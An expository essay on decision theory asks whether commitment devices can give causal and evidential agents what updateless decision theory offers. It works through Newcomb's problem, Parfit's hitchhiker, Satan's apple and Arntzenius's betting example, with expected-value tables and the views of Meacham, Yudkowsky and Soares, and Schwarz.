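# Can commitment devices do the work of updateless decision theory?

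## Commitment devices and updateless choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In its standard forms, the agent makes each decision as it comes up, using everything it knows by then. An updateless agent instead acts on the plan it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the theory of that name to Wei Dai, who set it out in 2009; several philosophers had reached similar rules in other ways.

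The two ways of choosing lead to the same choice in most decisions, but they often differ when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In such cases, an agent that chooses afresh can sometimes foresee that it will do badly. Defenders of choosing afresh say that the agent needs only a commitment device, not a new theory. A commitment device is anything done now that removes a later option or fixes the later choice, so that no real decision is left to make.

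### Expected value, evidential and causal

Both camps want the agent to maximise expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with one chance in five of paying $100 has an expected value of $20. Decision theorists measure value in utility, a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, but in the examples below a dollar can stand for a unit of utility.

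The difficulty lies in the probabilities. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* with a gap in the formula:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over every way *w* the world might be, u(w) is the utility of that world, and cr(w : a) stands for the agent's degree of belief in *w* as it bears on *a*, which the two theories define differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of *w* conditional on *a*, which is how likely the agent would think *w* on learning that it had done *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses, roughly, how likely *w* would be if the agent were to do *a* and everything outside the act's influence stayed as it is. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) sum up EDT as picking the act with the best news value and CDT as picking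 the act with the best causal effect.

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. An agent who follows EDT calculates that taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and so takes only B. Under CDT, the agent's choice can't change the probability *p* that the million is in B. Taking only B is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

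EDT looks worse in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set beside Newcomb's. In this imaginary world smoking does no harm. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 percent of its bearers a fatal cancer, against 1 percent of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000. Suppose that nine smokers in ten have the lesion and one non-smoker in ten. Conditional on smoking, the chance of escaping cancer is then 10.8 percent, and conditional on refraining it is 89.2 percent, so a simple application of EDT has the agent refrain: $892,000 against $109,000. But refraining removes no lesion. The causal agent sees this and smokes. (Some versions of EDT smoke as well, and the same versions take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

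Commitments distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding promises, one to take only box B, in force before the predictor decides, and one not to smoke, in force before the cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first and declines the second, because a commitment is itself an act and a causal agent values acts for what they cause. The first promise makes box B far more likely to be full, because the predictor responds to it, while the second has no effect on anyone's health.

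### Choosing an act, choosing a policy

A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy; carrying the umbrella today is an act. An updateful agent waits for its observation *o*, revises its beliefs, and picks the act with the highest value of

EU(a given o) = Σ P(w : a, o) · U(w)

An updateless agent starts from P₀, its beliefs before the observations in question, and picks the policy π with the highest value of

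EU(π) = Σ P₀(w : π) · U(w)

The agent then makes an observation and takes the action π assigns to that observation. P₀ is the prior, and a value calculated from it is an *ex ante* value. The colon still has to be given a causal or evidential interpretation, so updateless choice has causal and evidential versions.

A variant of Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave A behind on seeing B full. There are two possible observations and two acts for each, which makes four policies. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, their *ex ante* values are these:

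| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | $990,010 |
| take only B | take only B | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take only B | $10,010 |

An updateful agent who sees a full box compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If it sees an empty box, it compares nothing with $1,000 and again takes both. This is the policy in the third row. Causal and evidential agents both follow it, because once they can see the box's contents, their choice gives no further evidence about them. An updateless agent follows the policy in the first row.

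The best policy is also conditional. The agent takes the $1,000 when B is empty and leaves it when B is full, so an updateless agent does use what it observes. Meacham makes the same point about his own rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do. The agent ranks strategies by its initial beliefs, but what each strategy prescribes depends on the agent's current beliefs.

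The two methods often agree because, in many problems, the chance of each observation is the same under every policy, and what follows an observation depends only on the act performed there. The *ex ante* value of a policy is then the sum, over all observations, of each observation's probability times the value of the act the policy assigns to it. An agent can maximize this sum by picking the best act for each observation separately, which is what an updateful agent does anyway. The first condition fails in the transparent problem, where the chance of seeing a full box is 99 percent for an agent who would leave A behind on seeing it and 1 percent for an agent who would not.

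Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the reverse, so the policy selector does better wherever the two differ. This is right about *ex ante* value, but it does not settle what to do in front of a full box, where an agent who leaves A behind gives up $1,000 and can no longer gain anything by doing so.

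Evaluating policies instead of acts is not enough, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. The agent must also stop conditioning on what it has seen, because if it compares policies after taking account of the full box, it will still favour those on which it takes both boxes. Updateless choice still leaves some disputes about prediction unsettled. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The agent has nothing to observe beforehand, and MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless CDT defects just as ordinary CDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent cooperate, because the agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

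The formula does not specify which beliefs P₀ stands for. Meacham considers the agent's actual first beliefs but finds that choice arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all, and mentions a third candidate, the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. A commitment device leaves less room for choice, because the agent commits at a particular moment, with the beliefs it has then.

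### Two senses of binding

Meacham calls irrevocable commitment to a future course of action "binding", and he distinguishes two things this could mean. On one reading, an agent who can bind herself has extra acts available. Her successive decisions form a branching tree, and at each decision Meacham adds one binding act for every complete strategy. Each binding act has the same relevant outcome as following its strategy, so choosing it amounts to skipping to the end of the tree. He also allows partial binding acts, which prune branches from the tree by fixing the choice in some situations and leaving the rest open.

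On the other reading the agent has no extra options, only willpower. She can form a plan and will invariably carry it through.

The defence of ordinary decision theory needs the extra binding acts. Meacham argues that willpower alone does not help a strict follower of CDT or EDT. A plan that agrees with her theory at every step changes nothing, and if a plan departs from the theory at some step, she cannot carry it out and still follow the theory. A binding act avoids this problem because she completes it when her theory recommends it, and she never faces the awkward later choice. Some philosophers reply that rationality can require sticking to a plan one did well to adopt, a view known as resolute choice, but accepting that view means revising the theory.

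Meacham's binding acts are an idealisation, because they let an agent commit at every decision, without loss, to any strategy one could describe. Real devices are cruder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who joins a scheme that pays part of her wages into a retirement fund, with a penalty for withdrawals and a month's notice for leaving. She can still spend the money, so the scheme works as a commitment only if the penalty and notice period are enough that she will never want to accept them.

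### Changing tastes and changing information

Compared with the problems above, the retirement saver also has an unusual reason for wanting to bind herself: she expects her preferences to change. The classic treatment is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus orders his crew to bind him hard and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

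Strotz's consumer spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. The plan that looks best today will generally not look best later, because every date will have drawn nearer. As an invented example, suppose someone divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days she must wait, and can have either $100 on day 10 or $150 on day 13. On day 0 she values them at about 9.1 and 10.7, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 10 she values them at 100 and 37.5, so she takes the smaller. Strotz proves that, in his model, the consumer's plans stay consistent only if she discounts all future dates at one constant rate. Otherwise, if she foresees the inconsistency, she can either precommit by "precluding future options" or settle for the best plan that her later self will actually follow.

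Strotz deliberately leaves out risk and uncertainty, and his consumer knows everything from the start, so learning plays no role. His consumer's preferences change, whereas the disputes about updateless choice begin by assuming that preferences stay the same. When Meacham discusses whether a theory recommends itself, he considers only agents who expect to keep the same utilities, revise their beliefs in the standard way and almost certainly follow their decision rule. This excludes a drinker who avoids the bar because he expects to give in, someone who expects to forget a fact before she can bet on it, and Odysseus, if the Sirens change what he wants.

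Even with those cases set aside, agents still want to bind themselves. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent wants money just as much at the end as at the beginning; only its information has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold there. If it can't see box B, it faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, where it leaves the $1,000 and very probably collects the million.

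A blindfold would not help a follower of CDT, who takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them. Over time, the events she can affect change as well as her information. Soares and Fallenstein give an example that involves no observation. A causal agent is about to meet a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the rewriting will affect both players. After the copying, it refuses, even though its preferences are the same, because it can no longer causally affect the other player.

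### The dispute

All sides can accept the table of four policies. Before the prediction, followers of CDT and EDT would both choose to bind themselves to leaving the $1,000 if they find both boxes full. They disagree with supporters of updateless decision theory about what this implies for an agent who never had the chance to bind itself.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that being unable to make binding commitments is bad luck, like poverty, and not a fault in an agent's decision theory. In a passage that Meacham quotes, they write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". On their view, CDT or EDT with commitments is enough, and the losses of agents who cannot commit show only how useful commitments would have been.

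One of Yudkowsky and Soares's two objections is practical. Precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, so they call relying on "ad-hoc precommitments" "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". An agent that follows FDT acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act, without needing to precommit. MacDermott and colleagues likewise note that such an agent can achieve the same outcomes as one who had the device. The strength of the objection depends on the case. A device that used no resources, together with a day's notice, would answer the charges of expense and impracticality. The charge of inelegance is directed at using a new device for each new problem. A defender of CDT might answer it with one general commitment that covers them all, much as Elias Schmied's essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes.

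Yudkowsky and Soares's other objection would stand even if commitment devices were free. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Some causal decision theorists disagree, and Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as holding that it can be rational to bind oneself beforehand and equally rational, if unbound, to do the opposite when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. The dispute is partly about that word, but the substantive question is whether the *ex ante* value of a policy gives an agent any reason to follow it after making the observation. Commitments matter to the argument because they let an ordinary agent obtain that value without settling that question.

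Whether they succeed turns on the circumstances, and the same handful of questions keeps coming up.

- Did the agent see the problem coming? Nobody can bind herself for a situation that has never crossed her mind, unless the commitment is general enough to cover it unnamed.
- Was the commitment early enough? A promise to take one box changes a causal agent's prospects only if it is in force before the predictor fills the boxes.
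- Could others see it, or at least predict it? The promise earns its million through the predictor's response, and a promise that she has no means of detecting earns nothing.
- What did it cost? Penalties, notice periods and lost flexibility all come out of the gain.
- What did the agent already know? An updateful agent who has just seen a full box B would turn down a free device that bound it to leave the $1,000, though it would have accepted the same device a minute before the prediction.

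## Parfit's hitchhiker: one foreseen problem and one device

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He can't pay until they arrive, and by then paying will only make him worse off. He never denies himself for the sake of others, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The stranger can therefore tell that he won't pay.

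In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and being left there would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She has no way to enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy.

A hitchhiker who follows CDT won't pay. By the time he reaches the cash machine, he has already been rescued, so paying would cost him $1,000 and bring about nothing he wants. EDT gives him no reason to pay either, because he already knows he has reached the city and would learn from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer. He can foresee in the desert that he won't pay, so he can't honestly tell the driver that he will. She very probably notices and drives off without him.

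### What the device is worth

Suppose the hitchhiker can commit to paying before the driver decides. For instance, he might deposit $1,001 with a third party who will return it only on seeing the driver's receipt. At the cash machine, he would then save $1,000 by refusing to pay but lose the $1,001 deposit, so he would pay under either theory.

Treat this arrangement as free for the moment, and take 99 percent as the driver's accuracy both with people who will pay and with people who won't. In the desert, the hitchhiker's prospects are these:

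Bound to pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Not bound: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

He should pay at most the difference, $979,010, for the device. CDT and EDT agree on this amount because binding himself before the driver decides both causes a higher chance of rescue and is evidence of one.

With Yudkowsky and Soares's stakes, a binding commitment to pay is worth a great deal even if the driver is right only 70 percent of the time.

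| Driver's accuracy | Bound to pay | Not bound | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | $979,010 |
| 70% | −$300,700 | −$700,000 | $399,300 |
| 51% | −$490,510 | −$510,000 | $19,490 |
| 50% | −$500,500 | −$500,000 | −$500 |

For a driver with accuracy *p*, the gain from binding is $1,999,000 × *p* − $1,000,000, which reaches zero at about 50.03 percent. This threshold is close to one half because the fare is tiny compared with the value of a life. If the driver wanted $500,000, binding would be worthwhile only if she was right more than two-thirds of the time. With the 99 percent driver, the hitchhiker should be willing to bind himself to any fare up to about $989,900.

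### The same problem with boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the best policy was worth $990,010 and always taking both boxes was worth $11,000. The difference is again $979,010.

The match is exact because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the two problems have the same structure. In each, somebody gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent will then give up $1,000. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert gives the outcomes with the boxes. Rescue followed by payment goes from −$1,000 to $1,000,000, the payoff for taking only a full box B. Rescue without payment goes from $0 to $1,001,000, the contents of both boxes. Death goes from −$1,000,000 to $1,000, the amount left when B is empty. Adding the same amount to every outcome changes no comparison between options, so anyone who maximises expected value and refuses to pay the driver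 should also take both full boxes.

Many people nevertheless think that the hitchhiker should pay, while the most common view is that one should take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from how the stories are told. Death is vivid in the hitchhiker story, while the transparent problem draws attention to the money left in the box. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays the person who saved his life.

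That last difference makes the hitchhiker a less clean test of CDT than the boxes, where nobody is owed anything. If the hitchhiker would give up more than $1,000 to avoid betraying the driver, he loses by refusing to pay, and CDT tells him to pay without any device. The example tests CDT only if he cares only about his life and his money. Few readers can imagine themselves that way, so their confidence that he should pay may reflect their own decency more than any view about rational choice.

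Neither case requires all of FDT. FDT leaves the $1,000 even when the box is visibly full, and MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to its updatelessness rather than to its unusual treatment of causation. An updateless version of ordinary CDT would also leave the $1,000, because changing policy before the prediction would causally affect the prediction. It would pay the driver for the same reason.

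### What the driver has to notice

Accuracy is a convenient single number, but it hides what makes the device work. Write *a* for the chance that the driver rescues a hitchhiker who is bound to pay and *b* for the chance that she rescues one who isn't. Binding then gains him

(*a* − *b*) × $1,000,000 − *a* × $1,000

The first term is the extra chance of survival and the second is the expected fare. If the driver can't tell bound people from unbound ones, *a* equals *b*, the first term vanishes, and the hitchhiker has only committed himself to a payment. The first term also vanishes if she rescues everybody out of kindness, and the device then costs him $1,000 for no benefit. If she trusts nobody, the device makes no difference.

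Binding is worthwhile even if it only slightly raises the chance of rescue, though. Each percentage point of survival is worth $10,000, ten times the fare. If the driver rescued 51 percent of hitchhikers who had bound themselves to pay and 50 percent of the others, binding would still gain him $9,490. The explanatory article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* accordingly assumes only that the driver is fairly good at reading faces.

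Yudkowsky and Soares's driver detects lies, not future refusals. A hitchhiker who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would pass her test, then change his mind in the city and keep his money, doing better than anyone else in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude him by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know what they will do on arrival. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver does some of this screening herself. She asks "Have you really thought through what you'll do?", asks whether he is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will think another in the city, and watches his face as he answers.

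A deposit the driver doesn't know about could also influence her through the hitchhiker's self-knowledge. Because he knows he has made the deposit, he can truthfully say that he will pay, and she can recognise his honesty. If he can show her the paperwork, she doesn't need to be good at reading faces. She may still rescue most hitchhikers who are bound to pay and few who aren't, so he still gains from being bound.

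Ordinary people use deposits and contracts, but much of what they call precommitment is weaker. A reply to the online question *Is CDT with precommitment enough* observes that, in most cases, people can't fully move a decision from the future into the present. It gives the example of someone who thinks he has precommitted to do the dishes tomorrow. He has formed an intention, but he still has to decide tomorrow whether to do them. If the hitchhiker's promise is of this kind, a causal decision theorist can't count it as a commitment device.

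### The price of foresight

The figure of $979,010 assumes that the hitchhiker knows he is in the problem. If he must arrange the device before the journey, he has to multiply that figure by the chance that he will need the device. If that chance is one in a million, the device is worth 98 cents, so paying $1 for it would be a bad buy. A $100 device would be worth buying only if the chance were better than about one in 9,800.

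That budget also has to cover the thinking, because to buy the device he must first imagine breaking down in a desert, meeting a driver with this talent and being unable to pay on the spot. A second predicament, with a different predictor and a different temptation, needs a second device. A man who could list a thousand predicaments, each as unlikely and as costly as this one, would have $979 to spend on them all, and would remain exposed to any he had failed to list. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own agent needs no such list, complain that case-by-case precommitment is expensive and impractical, and this gives their complaint some support.

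Parfit's hitchhiker is a poor illustration of the complaint, however. When the driver pulls up, the hitchhiker knows what problem he faces and she hasn't yet decided. If he can bind himself then, he doesn't need to have foreseen the problem, and the whole $979,010 is available to pay for the device. He does need some general means of making promises binding, such as a legal system that enforces contracts, to be in place before he sets out. But the same system serves many other bargains, and he can benefit from it without foreseeing this one. Foresight becomes a burden when the prediction comes before the agent has heard of the problem.

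A device bought early may also hurt the agent in problems other than the one it was meant for. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, illustrates this with a game called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the second box is opaque. She then offers two boxes of her own, and puts a million dollars in the opaque one only if the agent would have taken both boxes in the original. Taking both of her boxes is clearly best. An agent committed to taking one box in the original game leaves with $1,000, while an agent who would have taken both leaves with $1,001,000.

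If both demons are always right, the commitment gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. Someone who thought the two problems equally likely would expect to do slightly better without it, even if it were free. Schwarz concludes that, without more information about the world, nobody can say which disposition is better to have.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims for FDT to what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. They grant that no theory is safe from a problem that punishes the agent for what it would do in a different one. Schwarz doubts that the Revenge is any less fair than the original. This dispute hardly matters to someone deciding whether to adopt a commitment device, who has to consider every situation the commitment will affect. A reader gave a better answer under Schwarz's post,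 which is that people constantly trust others based on their character, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right in the hitchhiker's case, since drivers who prefer passengers who pay are common enough, and a driver who rescues only cheats would be very strange. So the hitchhiker has some of the information that Schwarz says is missing, though only about drivers, not about predictors in general.

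### Competition in an evolving population

An agent that follows FDT pays the driver without having arranged anything beforehand, so it gets the benefit of a commitment device without needing one. It still loses the $1,000, and it also needs to know which things in the world depend on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for finding that out, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The answer is easy in the hitchhiker case because we are told that the driver predicts the hitchhiker. Outside such stories, the agent would have to judge whether anyone was predicting it, and how well.

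If agents do better by following FDT, we might expect them to multiply. Topper (2020) explores this in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, using a model in which FDT competes directly against other decision theories. Topper also finds that FDT does well on classical problems of game theory, and argues for extending it to human problems.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, FDT should never win less on average than CDT. Let K be the sum in the first box and M the sum that the predictor may put in the second. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, an agent disposed to leave K behind wins 0.98 × M − 0.99 × K more on average than one disposed to take both boxes. This difference is positive unless K is at least about 99 percent of M, and in that case an agent that applies FDT correctly takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. A population that rewarded average winnings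 in this game would therefore not favour CDT.

Schwarz had already raised doubts about arguments of this type in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which explains why he advised a journal against accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as it stood. He grants that selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But the result depends on the environment. If someone offers good options to agents that follow CDT and bad ones to agents that follow FDT, an engineer who wants a successful agent should build one that follows CDT. An evolutionary model can show only which agents do well in the games its designer chose.

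Schwarz adds that evolution could produce the same behaviour by changing what agents want. A causal agent who cares about a fellow prisoner's sentence as much as his own will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Similarly, a causal hitchhiker who would feel a broken promise as a loss of more than $1,000 can truthfully say that he will pay. He needs no device or change to his decision theory. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would choose a causal agent who cares about others. That agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

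An aversion to breaking promises is a serious rival explanation of why people keep promises to drivers. It doesn't help the purely selfish hitchhiker, because the terms of the problem fix his preferences. It also doesn't obviously have fewer drawbacks than a device, since a man who can't bear to break a promise will also keep promises he would do better to break.

Finally, Schwarz doubts that average success in a population shows which decision theory is correct. He would rather ask which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. By that standard, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. An agent who sees a full box gets $1,000 more by following CDT. So does an agent who sees an empty box, if the alternative is still to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his test is better.

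### From binding oneself to paying unbound

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment that it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay even without a commitment device. Everyone agrees that he should bind himself to pay if he can. Binding helps because it makes him predictably someone who will pay. A hitchhiker who would pay without being bound is just as predictable, and he doesn't have to pay for a device. They hold that, for practical purposes, the action matters and not the machinery that produced it.

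A causal decision theorist can accept the premises that it is better to be a person who will pay and that such a person needs no deposit, but reject the conclusion that an unbound man at the cash machine has a reason to hand over the money. Schwarz states this reply clearly in his discussion of binding. He writes that to commit oneself is to turn one's future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out the plan. He concludes that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who has bound herself to take one box will take it but won't *decide* to take it, because she no longer decides anything at that point.

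The same description fits the hitchhiker. If he lodges the deposit, he makes his one real decision in the desert, where it raises his chance of rescue from 1 percent to 99 percent. That effect is his reason to lodge it. Without the deposit, he still has to decide in the city whether to pay, and paying there can't improve anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the unbound hitchhiker should still take the desert into account. When an agent that follows FDT considers refusing to pay at the cash machine, it asks what would have happened if its decision procedure had produced a refusal there. The driver would probably have foreseen it, and the agent would probably have died. So even in the city, the agent still compares an expected −$10,990 for paying with −$990,000 for refusing, while a causal agent compares −$1,000 with nothing. Schwarz thinks FDT makes the wrong comparison, because he holds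 that how an agent came to face a choice usually doesn't affect what it should do. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the results settle the matter. In their view, the argument from precommitment gets its force from the argument from utility, which is that agents who act this way end up with more. Imagine a hundred hitchhikers who would pay and a hundred who would refuse. On average, 99 of the payers and one of the refusers reach the city. "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents," they write of the refusers. The one refuser who reaches the city is $1,000 richer than any of the 99 payers, and by Schwarz's standard he chose better than they did, since he faced the same choice and came away with more.

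These counts are consistent because the first starts in the desert, where the hitchhiker would choose his disposition if he could, and the second starts in the city, where he can choose only whether to pay. The argument from precommitment works only if the first count is relevant to the choice in the city, which causal decision theorists deny.

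## Satan's apple and a series of bets: whether the lack of a device excuses the theory

A selfish hitchhiker who can't bind himself will probably die in the desert, and a causal decision theorist blames the hitchhiker's circumstances rather than causal decision theory. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) defends the same excuse for agents whose long series of choices ends in disaster. Its central example has no predictor, and the agent learns nothing important during the series.

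### An apple in infinitely many pieces

Satan cuts an apple in half and keeps halving what remains forever. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, each piece is worth its share of the apple (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) and leaving the Garden has a value of -10.

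Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others and is no evidence about them either. Write *s* for the total value of the other pieces she will accept. Her prospects with the first piece are these:

| Other pieces Eve accepts | Refuse the first piece | Accept the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| finitely many | *s* | *s* + 1/2 |
| infinitely many | *s* − 10 | *s* − 10 + 1/2 |

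Accepting gains her 1/2 in either row, so both CDT and EDT tell her to accept. By the same reasoning, the second piece gains her 1/4, and even the hundredth gains her a tiny amount. She therefore accepts every piece, eats the whole apple and leaves the Garden, which is worth 1 − 10 = −9, while refusing every piece would have been worth 0. She can work this out before Satan makes his first offer.

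If Eve can bind herself at the start to accept the first 100 pieces and refuse the rest, she stays in the Garden with 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the apple. There is no best number to bind herself to, because one more piece is always better. Meacham deals with this by letting the standard theories permit any option that comes close enough to the upper limit, which here is 1.

The disaster requires infinitely many pieces. If Satan had only a thousand and expelled anyone who took more than 100, Eve would take 100, see that the next piece would get her expelled, and stop. With infinitely many pieces, no single piece determines whether she is expelled, so she never reaches one that she would do better to refuse.

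The theories' advice also depends on what Eve believes about herself. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if she thought accepting the first piece would cause her to accept all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, CDT would tell her to refuse. EDT would tell her to refuse even without that causal belief, if accepting were strong enough evidence that she would accept all the rest. As an invented example, suppose she starts out 1 percent confident that she will accept every piece, and thinks that otherwise she has an even chance of stopping for good at each one. After ten acceptances she should be about 91 percent confident that she will accept them all. EDT would have told her to stop well before then, but CDT would not have, as long as she still believed that her choices didn't influence one another.

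A device for Eve has to be nearly perfect, whereas in the desert a device was worth having even if it raised the chance of rescue by only one percentage point. Arntzenius and colleagues note that binding is useless if Eve has even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each piece she has committed to refuse. Even if that chance were one in ten million, she would accept infinitely many pieces with probability 1. A mere plan is no better, because if she resolves to stop after a million pieces and is free to reconsider, she will have the same reason to accept the next piece as she had to accept the first.

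### Ten bets with the results announced

The apple is a problem for both theories, but *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (Arntzenius 2007) gives an example that is a problem only for EDT. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, play a series of games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each one. Before each game, the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The Yankees are the better bet, with an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, compared with −$0.70 for the Red Sox.

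Just before the agent bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet, but not which team will win. If she follows EDT and hears that she will win, she compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox. Either way she bets on the Red Sox. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7. An agent who follows CDT reasons that her bet can't affect the game, stays 90 percent confident that the Yankees will win, and bets on them every time, for an expected net gain of $7.

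Before the first announcement, EDT also favours the Yankees. An evidential agent who can bind herself at that point will commit to betting on them in all ten games, and she too can expect to finish $7 ahead. She should be willing to pay up to $14 for the device, or for earplugs that keep her from hearing the announcements.

Besides his complaint about the money, Arntzenius proposes that a rational agent should not be able to foresee that new evidence alone will, on average, raise or lower how much she wants an option. The evidential bettor violates this requirement because she prefers the Yankees now and knows that she will prefer the Red Sox whatever the predictor tells her.

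CDT's $7 depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that the agent doesn't know she follows CDT and has no opinion about which bet she will place. Suppose instead that she expects to bet on the Yankees and then hears that she will lose. She infers that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT she should switch. But once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, so she should switch back. A causal agent who knew herself well would therefore have a use for the device too.

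### A traveller who keeps turning back

Meacham takes from Reed Richter an example of a traveller with the same difficulty. Weeks ago, Death reliably predicted whether the traveller would go to Damascus or Aleppo, and made an appointment to meet him there. The traveller is now in the desert, an hour's walk from each city and five hours from nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he follows CDT and turns round. The same happens when he walks towards Damascus. After four hours of going back and forth, he is tired and thirsty, and makes for the nearer city.

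Binding himself at the start to walk to one of the cities would spare him those four hours, though it wouldn't save him from Death. EDT doesn't have this problem. So a device helps both theories with the apple, EDT with the bets, and CDT in the desert.

### The Binding Principle and the argument from riches

Meacham generalizes the excuse that Arntzenius and colleagues make for Eve into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The three philosophers hadn't put it in those words, but they confirmed to Meacham that this was their position.

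The principle needs some restriction, because it would otherwise excuse a rule that requires agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Meacham suggests restricting it to theories whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, her utilities and her options.

Even then, the principle is less neutral between CDT and EDT than it looks, because it affects the "why ain'cha rich" argument. Followers of EDT usually leave Newcomb's problem far richer than followers of CDT, and both groups can predict this. Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagined the winners asking, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answered that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Meacham thinks this answer shows only that CDT is consistent. An evidential decision theorist will reply that if an act predictably brings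 a reward, even one paid in advance, it is rational.

Causal decision theorists can do better by finding cases in which followers of EDT end up poor. Gibbard and Harper used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where EDT does as badly as CDT. The Yankees and Red Sox bets are another case. Losing money should also count against EDT if it counts against CDT.

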